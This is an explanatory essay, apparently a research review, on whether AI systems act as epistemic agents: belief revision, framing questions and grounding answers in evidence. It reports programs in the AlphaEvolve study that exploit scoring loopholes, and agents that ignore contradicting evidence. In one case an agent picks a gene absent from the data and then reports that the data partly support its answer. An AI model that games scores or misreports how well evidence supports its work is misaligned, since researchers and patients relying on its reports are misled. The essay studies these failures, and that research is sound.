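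They also altered the internal activity of some models so that a model gave the answer it would have given after a different record. In two small models, sixteen new tosses removed most of this implanted answer, but the models kept much more of an answer based on a real record. In a larger model, the implanted answer lasted. So finding or creating an internal state that produces the right answer is not enough to show that the model holds that answer as it would hold a belief based on evidence.

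Li and colleagues suggest that these models estimate the amount of evidence behind an answer afresh from the text each time, rather than keeping count of it. Their results with written reasoning support this. When three of the models wrote down the counts before answering, they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a record or a summary. They also followed the total they had written when they had miscounted. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

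Models therefore do resist revision, and the Toronto paper's claim that their outputs don't is too simple. But if models don't reason in writing first, how much they resist depends heavily on how someone words the evidence and the question. People have a milder version of this problem, since psychologists have found that human confidence also depends too little on the amount of evidence. A statistician who keeps her counts in a notebook still knows what she found, and if an AI agent has belief-like states that respond properly to evidence, those states may likewise belong to the model and its notes together. An agent that replaces old records with a summary to save space may therefore give new patients too much or too little weight.

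### Claims, facts and self-reports

An epistemic agent also has to distinguish between what someone says and what is true. Li and colleagues tested a simple form of this by telling models that a source had reported a coin's probability of heads, and that the source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A careful observer would trust the less accurate source less from the start, and would drop a report once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models they could study most closely, only Qwen3-32B did both.

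When asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B still treated the report as a fixed rule after sixteen tosses. It revised the report when the researchers instead asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, although the two questions have the same correct answer. This bears on the condition about evidence, because Llama could use evidence that a source was unreliable, which a thermometer can't do at all, but only when the question was worded in a particular way.

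Monitoring one's own competence is a further requirement. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for predicting the other answers as all the remaining answers together. This counts against the claim that a model's expressions of uncertainty are unrelated to what it will do.

But the result doesn't show that the models are well calibrated. A well-calibrated model's 80% predictions are right about 80% of the time. A model could answer all sixteen questions consistently and still be badly wrong about who has kidney disease. The result also doesn't show that the model introspects. Someone who wants to know how strongly she expects rain usually just looks at the sky, and a model could answer by going back to the patient's record.

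A model's statements can also differ from its behavior. After a record of 64 coin tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of the next outcome followed the proportion of heads fairly well, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. Its stated estimate hardly followed the proportion, with a slope of 0.02. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model believes something because it is disposed to say it, but on that account Llama would have two conflicting beliefs about the same coin. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, gave estimates much closer to the record after it wrote out a count of the heads.

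Li and colleagues leave open whether a model can predict how much weight it gives its own beliefs. Asking for such a prediction would be a good test of self-knowledge, because researchers could compare it with how much the model's answer actually changes. It would also be more informative than asking a model about its aims. When Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT whether it tries to give true answers, it replied that it always does, but training could have produced that reply whether or not it was true.

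### Aiming at the truth

Cappelen and Dever have a better argument that models aim at truth. A heart has the function of pumping blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so, and a juicer has the function of extracting juice because its designers intended it to. They argue that training can give a model an aim in a similar way, since it keeps settings inside the model that score well and changes those that score badly. Because the people who wrote the training text were mostly trying to say true things, a model that learns to continue their text comes to aim at truth too.

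The training text also contains novels, advertisements and lies, and a model scores well by predicting those too. Cappelen and Dever discuss an objection from the philosopher Emma Borg, who thinks the standard for model output is plausibility rather than truth. They reply that people are often biased or careless with the truth, yet we still say they aim at it. Their reply accounts for a model's errors, but not for the fact that this kind of training counts correctly predicting a lie as a success.

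Reinforcement training rewards whole answers, so if a system's aims come from what training favours, they depend on which answers earn the reward. Training on human ratings favours answers that people approve of, while training on problems with checkable solutions favours correct ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that rewards only adjust statistical tendencies. Cappelen and Dever would answer that evolution also keeps some features and discards others, and that it would be unfair to accept that evolution can create aims but deny that training can.

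But epistemic agency requires more than an aim in this sense. A heart has a function but isn't trying to do anything, while Sosa's account requires someone who is trying to get a question right. Testing whether an AI system is trying to do this requires a case where the true answer isn't the rewarded one. For example, if developers train the hospital's agent on doctors' ratings of its reports and it learns that doctors prefer positive findings, they could check whether it still reports that the drug has no effect.

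## Framing questions

An AI system that tries hard to get the right answer can still be working on the wrong question. To frame a question, someone has to notice a gap in what people know, decide that this gap matters more than others, and state the question so that it can be answered. They often have to revise it when the results surprise them. Suppose a surgeon notices that patients on a certain drug seem to have fewer kidney problems. Her team decides to study this before studying infections, and defines what counts as a kidney problem. If the drug turns out to help only patients who have taken it for years, the team may need to ask about length of treatment instead.

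### Having a question and receiving one

Jane Friedman's *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) uses the term *interrogative attitudes* for states such as wondering and curiosity, whose objects are questions rather than statements. For example, people can believe that it will rain, but they can only wonder *whether* it will. Someone with such an attitude has the question on her research agenda. She aims to answer it and is sensitive to information that bears on it. A detective and a trash collector might pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime, because only she aims to find out.

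Friedman also argues that anyone inquiring into a question has suspended judgement about it, so there is something wrong with wondering about a question whose answer one already knows. Archer disagrees in *Wondering about What You Know*, arguing that interrogative attitudes do more than take people from ignorance to knowledge.

In *Intentions and Inquiry*, Daniel Friedman (2024) argues that inquiry doesn't require wonder. He describes a disenchanted scientist who isn't curious about the question assigned to her but still runs experiments to answer it. She is clearly inquiring. Someone who daydreams about subatomic particles wonders about them but isn't inquiring, because he has no plan to find anything out. Friedman concludes that inquiry requires intending to answer a question and acting on that intention. Drucker, in *Wondering on and with Purpose*, also distinguishes between having a question,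 being curious about it and wondering about it. A person can therefore receive a question from someone else and make it her own.

A person can appear to investigate a question without really inquiring into it. Daniel Friedman discusses Jane Friedman's example of Detective Morse, who goes through the motions of investigating a murder he committed himself. If decisive evidence came within reach, a real inquirer would collect it, but Morse would cover it up. The same kind of test works on a machine because it depends on what the machine does with evidence, not on whether it feels curious.

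A faulty question also tests whether a system is really inquiring. Jane Friedman's example is "What colour was Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari?" Anyone who realises that Jefferson didn't have a Ferrari should stop asking. "How much does the drug protect the kidneys?" has the same fault if the drug doesn't protect them at all, and such a system should report the fault instead of supplying a number.

The choice of question matters because it also determines what an inquirer ignores. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Jane Friedman (2020) imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To get the count right, she has to ignore a huge number of other things she could learn in that hour. If the hospital's agent compares only kidney complications, it may never check whether patients on the drug bled more during surgery. Philosophy offers less help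 with choosing between questions. Friedman points out that epistemologists rarely discuss when to wonder about something or whether to start investigating it right away.

### Choosing the problem before the system starts

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that people choose the problem before they start the AI system. Its main example is the search for a solid material to carry lithium ions inside a battery. A good material has to conduct ions well, remain stable where it touches other parts of the battery, and be practical to manufacture. The AI system MatterGen can generate candidate materials for whichever property its users specify, but battery scientists have to judge which property is holding the field back, taking into account which experiments their laboratories can run. A better scaffold (the software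 built around the model) wouldn't help, because it only runs after someone has made this choice.

Bisht and colleagues think AI also makes people worse at choosing. They describe a version of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. AI methods need a number to optimise, and conductivity is easier to quantify than how well a material would suit a factory.

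Scientists also don't publish much of what they know about which questions are worth pursuing. Several laboratories may have tried a family of battery materials and given up without publishing, so a model trained on published papers could mistake the dead end for a promising gap. Better data could help. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

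They also tested whether different models suggest different ideas. The test used 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, with 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them. In the other, it read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend the work. Each model did each task ten times per paper. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers closer in meaning had more similar lists.

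The second task has many good answers, so Bisht and colleagues expected much more variety. But for the materials papers, the average similarity between answers from different providers was 0.64, compared with 0.72 between repeated answers from one model. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. They estimated that ten hypotheses about a materials paper contained 2.9 distinct ideas if they all came from one model, and only 3.6 if they came from ten different models.

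Some similarity was inevitable, since every answer had to extend the same paper. The experiment also compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show that ten scientists would have differed more. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings pushes models towards familiar ideas, but models that learned from much the same literature might converge even without that training. The result is still a good reason not to treat a second company's model as an independent source of ideas.

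### Stating a problem so that a machine can work on it

People may know which problem they care about but find it hard to state. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, guided by how well each version scores. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that calculates the score. AlphaEvolve cannot change that function.

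Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem, because they kept having to change how they had specified it. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a structure with as few hyperplanes as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found a fairly good solution, but then had no measure of whether its new ideas were getting closer to a better one. The participant asked about partial scores for near misses, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them.

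Some programs also scored well without solving anything. One changed what the length of a list meant. Participants would think an experiment was going well, then find that the program was exploiting a loophole, which they had to close before starting again. Bäuerle and colleagues call this gradual discovery of what one wants from an experiment *intentmaking*.

The software did some of this work too. One AI assistant drafted the starting program and the scoring function from a short description, and another flagged known loopholes. One mathematician deliberately wrote little because it was easier to correct the assistant's guess than to specify everything in advance. The mathematicians still decided whether the problem as written was the one they cared about.

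The study probably overstates how much of this work is framing a question. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish learning about the mathematics from learning how AlphaEvolve behaves, and the latter is more like calibrating an instrument. A system that didn't need a numerical score would remove some of the work, but not the need to choose a problem. Even the AI systems that have proved long-standing conjectures worked on problems that people had posed.

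### How AI tools change the questions people ask

Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But Bisht and colleagues report from the same study that the range of topics shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption, and scientists' engagement with one another fell by 22%. Work that used AI moved towards the areas with the most data.

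Scientists who take up AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as ambition or funding, so AI may not account for the whole gap in publications. The study also covers several eras of AI, so it is weak evidence about today's agents in particular. Still, people chose the questions in these papers and the range of questions narrowed anyway, so human control over the choice doesn't keep it free of the tools' influence.

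Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, suggests one way this could happen. On this account, a person deciding whether to ask something weighs how much uncertainty the answer would remove now, how much effort getting it would take, what it might bring later, and the value of leaving the question open. Someone who gets used to quick, easy answers may gradually find long inquiries less attractive. This is a hypothesis for future studies to test.

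### Making surprise and curiosity computable

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to give machines more of the motives that lead scientists to their questions. They propose definitions of curiosity, surprise and interest that apply to both people and machines and that a computer can calculate. Developers have already built a simple form of curiosity into game-playing programs by rewarding the programs for actions whose consequences the programs cannot predict well. These programs learned to play many games without using the games' scores.

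Computer scientists often measure surprise as *surprisal*, which is higher the more improbable an observation was, or as *Bayesian surprise*, which is higher the more the observation changes one's beliefs. Each pattern of static on an untuned television is extremely improbable, so its surprisal is high, but its Bayesian surprise is close to zero because the viewer learns nothing from it.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses Bayesian surprise to choose its own hypotheses. The user supplies data but no question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and other parts of the system write and run an analysis to test it. To measure how much the result changes the model's beliefs, the system repeatedly asks the model whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result.

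Suppose the hypothesis is that the hospital's drug lowers the risk of the complication, and the system asks ten times. Before seeing the result, the model answers "true" eight times. The system represents the model's belief as a curve over the possible values of θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The curve is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each starts at 1. The system adds the "true" answers to *a* and the "false" answers to *b*:

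before: Beta(1 + 8, 1 + 2) = Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75

After seeing the result, the model answers "true" only once, and the system adds the new answers to the old ones:

after: Beta(9 + 1, 3 + 9) = Beta(10, 12), with a mean of about 0.45

The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new curve from the old one:

∫ after(θ) ln [after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ ≈ 2.43

The divergence would be zero if the two curves were the same. AutoDiscovery counts a result as a surprise only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5, as it does here. If the model had answered "true" all ten times after seeing the result, the mean would have risen to 0.86 and the divergence would have been 0.58. AutoDiscovery would not have counted this as a surprise, because the result would only have strengthened the model's existing belief.

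The system then looks for new hypotheses mainly near those that produced surprises, while also trying less explored directions. On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, it found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods. Agarwal and colleagues also had people with advanced degrees in science and technology rate hypotheses from searches with different rewards. The scores run from 0 to 1.

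| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Searching for Bayesian surprise was by far the best way to find hypotheses that surprised people, but people did not rate those hypotheses as more interesting or useful. Agarwal and colleagues think interest and usefulness may be too subjective to measure well. Still, these ratings suggest that Bayesian surprise can help a system notice a gap but not decide whether the gap matters.

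*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024) describes SciMuse, which produces research ideas for individual scientists using a language model and a map of concepts from 58 million papers. More than 100 research group leaders rated how interesting they found over 4,400 of these ideas. Even with these ratings, Krenn and Champion, who discuss SciMuse as one of their own projects, say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Psychologists often describe interest as a combination of novelty and the impression that one could understand the thing, but nobody has a good way to compute that impression.

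Curiosity has the same problem. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) concludes that researchers haven't defined curiosity in models well enough to say which of a model's questions express it. Imitating curiosity can still be useful. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Did Apple Fall* that models did better on some tasks when told to follow a curious person's strategies. AutoDiscovery's instructions also describe the model as "a curious researcher".

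### What AutoDiscovery has chosen to investigate

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) opened AutoDiscovery to outside researchers in February 2026. By the end of May, these researchers had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses in fields from oncology to music cognition, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026). In The AI Economy's *Ai2's AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*, Bodhisattwa Majumder, one of AutoDiscovery's developers, described the idea as "taking away the goal."

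Cancer researchers ran AutoDiscovery on melanoma and breast cancer data. It recovered some findings they expected, such as the importance of immune activity in melanoma. Ai2 reports that it also found possible associations involving very strong immune responses in melanoma, and relationships in breast cancer that may be linked to the risk of spread to the lymph nodes. Neither was among the team's initial hypotheses. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute would run the system locally, which keeps clinical data secure. A month later, Ai2 (2026) reported that AutoDiscovery had found an unexpected signal in The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the most studied cancer datasets, and that Providence researchers had since confirmed it.

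These results count against any claim that AI systems can only work on hypotheses that people give them. Bisht and colleagues' claim about *problems* is better supported, since people chose to study cancer and chose the datasets. The version of AutoDiscovery that Agarwal and colleagues describe instructs the model to use only the data provided, so it can't generate questions that need new measurements or conclude that the answer lies elsewhere. People chose that restriction when they designed the system, so it doesn't show a limit on AI systems in general.

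### Inherited questions

Most human researchers don't choose their problems from scratch either. A doctoral student often joins a laboratory that already has a topic, a dataset and a grant. HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* describes how communities of inquirers tend to agree on the questions that anyone with a serious view on a topic has to address. A newcomer learns these questions along with the subject.

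In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) suggest that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers extend or recombine what is already thinkable, and that AI is very good at this work. They still hold that framing meaningful questions "remains deeply human", because scientists at their best can see that nobody has yet asked the important question. But this compares AI with scientists at their best. If only an epistemic agent can frame a question, and framing one requires that kind of originality, then most working scientists don't show their epistemic agency by framing questions.

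Bisht and colleagues give Dan Shechtman's work as an example of such originality. In 1982, he saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible, and he received a Nobel Prize for the discovery 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation because it contradicted everything in the model's training text. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity similarly claims that a language model trained only on texts from before 1966 would not be curious about the length of the coast of Britain.

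Both are predictions about models, and researchers could test the second by training a model on old texts. People also fail this kind of test. Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to his finding for several years, and hardly anyone in 1966 was curious about the length of the coast. Bisht and colleagues make their best point in reply, which is that one should compare AI systems with science as a whole, where rivals and replication attempts correct individual mistakes. This correction requires only that some scientists see things differently from the rest, but their experiment gives some reason to doubt that a group of current models would have the same variety of views.

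### The hospital's question

The hospital team noticed the gap and chose to study it, and the agent did more than the team to make the question precise. A system like AutoDiscovery might have found the gap by itself, but only if the records contradicted its model's predictions. If the model had already predicted that the drug protected the kidneys, a strong result in the drug's favour wouldn't have counted as a surprise, even though the surgeons would have found it very useful.

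The surgeons may really want to know whether to start patients on the drug a week before an operation. The records don't show this, because it is a fact about the surgeons' plans, but the agent could ask them. *What Makes a Question Curious?* warns that questions from a model can burden or steer people, so the agent should ask only when the answer would change its analysis. If the surgeons do want to know this, the agent can look for patients who started the drug shortly before surgery.

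The team might also want to know what else is worth asking. Asking models from four companies would probably produce fewer new ideas than the team expects. A nurse might mention that patients on the drug get too dizzy to walk after surgery, which the records wouldn't show if nobody had written it down.

Developers could test whether the agent can revise a question as well as state one. They could give it records of patients who had all taken the drug for years, then ask how well the drug works when patients start it a week before surgery. A good agent would report that it can't answer the question from these records and say what data it would need. If it gives a percentage anyway, the surgeons will have an answer to a question they didn't ask, and they may not learn this from the report.

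## Interpreting evidence

Once a question has been chosen, someone has to work out what the evidence supports. Nearly every account of epistemic agency requires an agent to respond to evidence, or at least to be able to. The accounts share this condition because their other conditions depend on it. Someone who monitors her own competence is responding to evidence about herself, and the reasons she gives other people are useful to them only if her conclusion depended on those reasons.

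A correct answer doesn't show that anyone met the condition. Ingrid was right that the neighbourhood was dangerous, but she concluded it from seeing a black cat. A language model has far more ways than Ingrid to be right regardless of the evidence in front of it, because it was trained on so much published science. For instance, the hospital's agent could have taken its conclusion about the drug from old papers rather than the patients' records.

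Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by reading the steps between the evidence and the answer, or by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. Both methods produced large sets of results in 2026.

### Labelling the steps in an agent's reasoning

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four of the domains, including molecular simulation and atomic force microscopy, the agents mostly had to carry out a known kind of procedure. In three others, they had to discover something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution from chemical tests, or the layout of a circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between.

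The experiments used three models, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, each with two simple scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning and actions in a single stream of text. In the other, it returns structured commands for the software to carry out. The best agents scored nearly perfectly on procedures with plenty of guidance, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the molecule and ion tasks. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%.

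Ríos-García and colleagues studied the reasoning itself in a sample of 626 ReAct traces, each the full record of one run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements about results, commitments to an answer or final answers. It then added links between steps, which could show that a test addressed a hypothesis, that a piece of evidence informed a judgement or contradicted a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis replaced another. Software can search the resulting diagram of each run for patterns. For example, a piece of evidence counts as unused if no link leads from it to a later step.

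| What happened in the trace | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues found much the same patterns whether the agents were following a procedure or investigating something unknown. They conclude that the agents carry out scientific work without reasoning scientifically.

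In one run, for example, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the compound's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. Sonnet wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. In another run, it retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, then ignored the list and guessed structures one at a time.

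The researchers also started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from earlier runs. When the task was building a machine-learning model, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve the results. When it was identifying ions or molecules, agents usually benefited only if they received nearly the whole successful run. Agents that received nearly all of a failed run recovered at most 12% of the time. A chemist who takes over a colleague's failing experiment near the end might not save it either, but she would have the evidence she needed to notice that something was wrong.

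### How far to trust the labels

A trace counts toward the 68% if it contains even one piece of unused evidence, so the figure doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. Under the labelling instructions, every tool output also counts as evidence, even a list of files. This probably helps explain why unused evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82%) and least common where agents had to investigate something unknown (60%). It may also explain why Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, left evidence unused in 81% of its traces, while GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest share, at 35%. Sonnet made more tool calls, so it had more chances to leave a result unused.

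The 71% figure has a similar weakness. It counts every trace in which the agent's beliefs never changed, including any in which the first hypothesis was correct and the agent had nothing to revise. A more informative measure is the share of traces in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor considered an alternative. That share was about a quarter for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which is a serious failure rate but far below 71%.

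Sonnet, one of the three models under study, produced the labels. Experts checked them on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7%, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. But they mostly judged labels and links that Sonnet had already made, which is a poor way to find links it missed. Sonnet was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and every missing link makes evidence look unused. The revision figures also need some caution, because the paper's detailed table has Sonnet 4.5 revising a refuted belief in 41% of traces and GPT-4o in 21%, while the accompanying text gives 4% and 1%.

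Even perfect labels would describe only what the model wrote. A model can use a result without mentioning it, or mention one that had no effect on its answer. People's lab notebooks would have the same drawback, and Ríos-García and colleagues report no results of any kind from people doing these tasks. They contrast the agents with a human practitioner who adapts to the problem, but working chemists also collect readings they never use. Without a human comparison, nobody can say how much lower than 68% the chemists' figure would be.

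The models date from 2024 and 2025, and AI has advanced since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. This does not show whether newer models also use evidence better. Changing the evidence they are given is a better test of that than reading what they write.

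### Changing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, call an answer *evidence-grounded* if it changes when the evidence for it changes and otherwise stays the same. Whether an answer is grounded therefore depends on what would happen with different data, which a single run can't establish. To prove this, they imagine, for any run, two agents that take the same steps and give the same answer on the original data but respond differently when the data change. Any score based only on the original run must be the same for both agents, even though only one is grounded.

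They therefore ran each agent on several versions of the same data:

- In the *intact* version, they shuffled the rows and renamed the samples, which leaves the correct answer unchanged.
- In the *withdrawn* version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer.
- In the *reversed* version, they edited the data to support a different answer.

Before running any agents, the researchers chose a statistic that determines which answer the data support. They recalculated it on every edited file to check that the edit had worked, because an agent that ignores a failed edit has done nothing wrong.

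One benchmark question was which gene researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic for each gene is its average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value in the original file and is also the benchmark's answer. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the file. They reversed it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which made PAX7 look like the endothelial gene.

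They ran six agents on this question, 16 runs in all, and every run gave PECAM1 on the original file.

| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1, with a report that the data can't decide | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| All others (11 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

The two Terra runs could have reached PECAM1 by elimination, since the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types. The eleven runs in which the answer never changed look more like recall. In one of them, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list", chose it anyway as "the only option left", and then reported that the data partly supported its answer. Zhang and Li use the term *noticing without acting* for cases like this, where the agent records a change in its notes but doesn't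 revise its conclusion.

*Evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA) turns this into a score. Let *E* be the original data, *W* the data with the evidence withdrawn and *R* the data with it reversed. Write *a*(*E*) for the agent's answer on *E*, *c* for the correct answer, and *c*′ for the answer that the reversed data support. Then EGA is the probability that all of these hold:

*a*(*E*) = *c*

*a*(*W*) ≠ *a*(*E*), or the agent reports that *W* can't settle the question

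*a*(*R*) = *c*′

On the endothelial question, the agents' accuracy is 16 out of 16, but their EGA is 3 out of 16. The benchmark would never reveal this difference. It gives all sixteen runs full marks after the deletion. After the swap, it gives full marks to the eleven runs that ignored the data and no marks to the five that followed the data.

### What agents already know

Zhang and Li repeated this for 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, taken from an existing benchmark of 193 questions. Most of the 193 could not be answered with any single statistic.

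| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, running Sonnet 5 | 100% | not measured | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude models scored 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and some background, so the data added just 12 percentage points. Their EGA was 41%. These changes weren't random noise, because shuffling and renaming the data altered the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

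Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest EGA. With only six agents, this could be chance, and part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answers after the deletion without saying that anything was missing. When a stricter version of the score requires agents to say that something is missing, every agent drops to between 17% and 28%. Still, the results give no evidence that more accurate models are better grounded.

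An agent might ignore reversed data because it can't analyse them or because it relies on what it already knows. To test which, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the question. An agent could still calculate which gene was most active in which cells but could no longer recognise PECAM1. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while accuracy with data hardly changed. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

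This is the most informative result in the study. The agents were able to read the reversed data correctly, but in about a third of runs they failed to do so because they recognised the names. Hiding the names also removes other clues, such as which genes belong together, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation, but it probably accounts for most of such a large change.

Lack of skill does limit the agents on unfamiliar material. Zhang and Li also used four problems with invented genetic data, where the agents could rely little on memory. When Zhang and Li reversed the data, the agents' answers changed to match about as often as repeated runs on the same data agreed with each other, but the answers were usually too imprecise to count as correct. On the original data, Opus 5.5 passed 42% of the time and Haiku never passed.

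### When to keep an answer against odd data

A biologist who opened the swapped file wouldn't conclude that PAX7 marks endothelial cells. She would suspect that someone had mixed up two columns. Whether she is right to hold on to her answer depends on how sure she was beforehand and how likely such a mix-up is. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the data = odds before × (chance of these data if her answer is right ÷ chance of these data if the rival answer is right)

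Suppose she starts out 10,000 to 1 confident in PECAM1 and thinks that one file in 1,000 contains an error of this kind. If PAX7 really were the marker, she would certainly see this pattern. Her odds are then 10,000 × 1/1,000, or 10 to 1 in favour of PECAM1, and she should keep her answer. Now suppose a hospital team is only 4 to 1 confident that the drug helps, and thinks there is one chance in 20 that faulty records would make a helpful drug look harmful. If the records show harm, the odds are 4 × 1/20, or 5 to 1 *against* the drug. The team should change its mind. (These figures are invented.)

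Under EGA, someone who gave the biologist's response, keeping PECAM1 and explaining that the file must be faulty, would count as ungrounded, although she had thought harder about the evidence than someone who just read off PAX7. The wording of the endothelial question makes this worse, because the question is about which gene researchers *used*, and a textbook is a good source for that. When PECAM1 is missing from the file, it is sensible to choose it as the most likely of the four options.

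This defence would apply to the agents if they had reasoned like the biologist, but most of them apparently didn't. Zhang and Li report that most runs that kept the original answer on reversed data never mentioned a conflict. Agents also did only slightly better when the reversed data looked ordinary. A biologist wouldn't find a change in the proportions of different cells suspicious, yet agents followed such changes in only 67% of runs, compared with 61% overall.

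The agents' ratings of how well the data supported their answers did reflect the conflict. Agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of runs that followed the reversed data, but in only 13% of runs that kept the old answer. A lower rating would give a reader a useful warning, even though the agent had named no conflict and given an answer that the data didn't support.

Part of the problem was the format of the test, which required agents to pick an answer. In 35% of the withdrawal runs, agents reported that the data couldn't decide the question, but in 84% of those cases they still picked the original answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the share of credit that agents got for the original answer after a withdrawal fell by more than half, while accuracy on the original data stayed the same. The option didn't solve the problem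 of reversed data, where there is enough evidence to support a different answer.

The hospital could run a version of this test on its own agent. It could remove the column that records who took the drug, in which case a well-grounded agent would report that it can't answer the question. Or it could swap that column's entries so that the patients on the drug have the higher rate of complications. A well-grounded agent would then report a higher risk or explain why the records may be wrong. If the twelve-page report still opens with a one-third reduction in risk, the figure didn't come from the hospital's patient data.

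### Inventing a training method

Multiple-choice questions test only a small part of interpreting evidence. In open-ended research, nobody supplies the options, and the researcher has to decide which experiments to run and when a result is good enough to report.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and told them to invent a new way of training language models. It compared their results with a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. In reinforcement training, a model usually learns from a single score for each attempt. That method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also uses written feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed.

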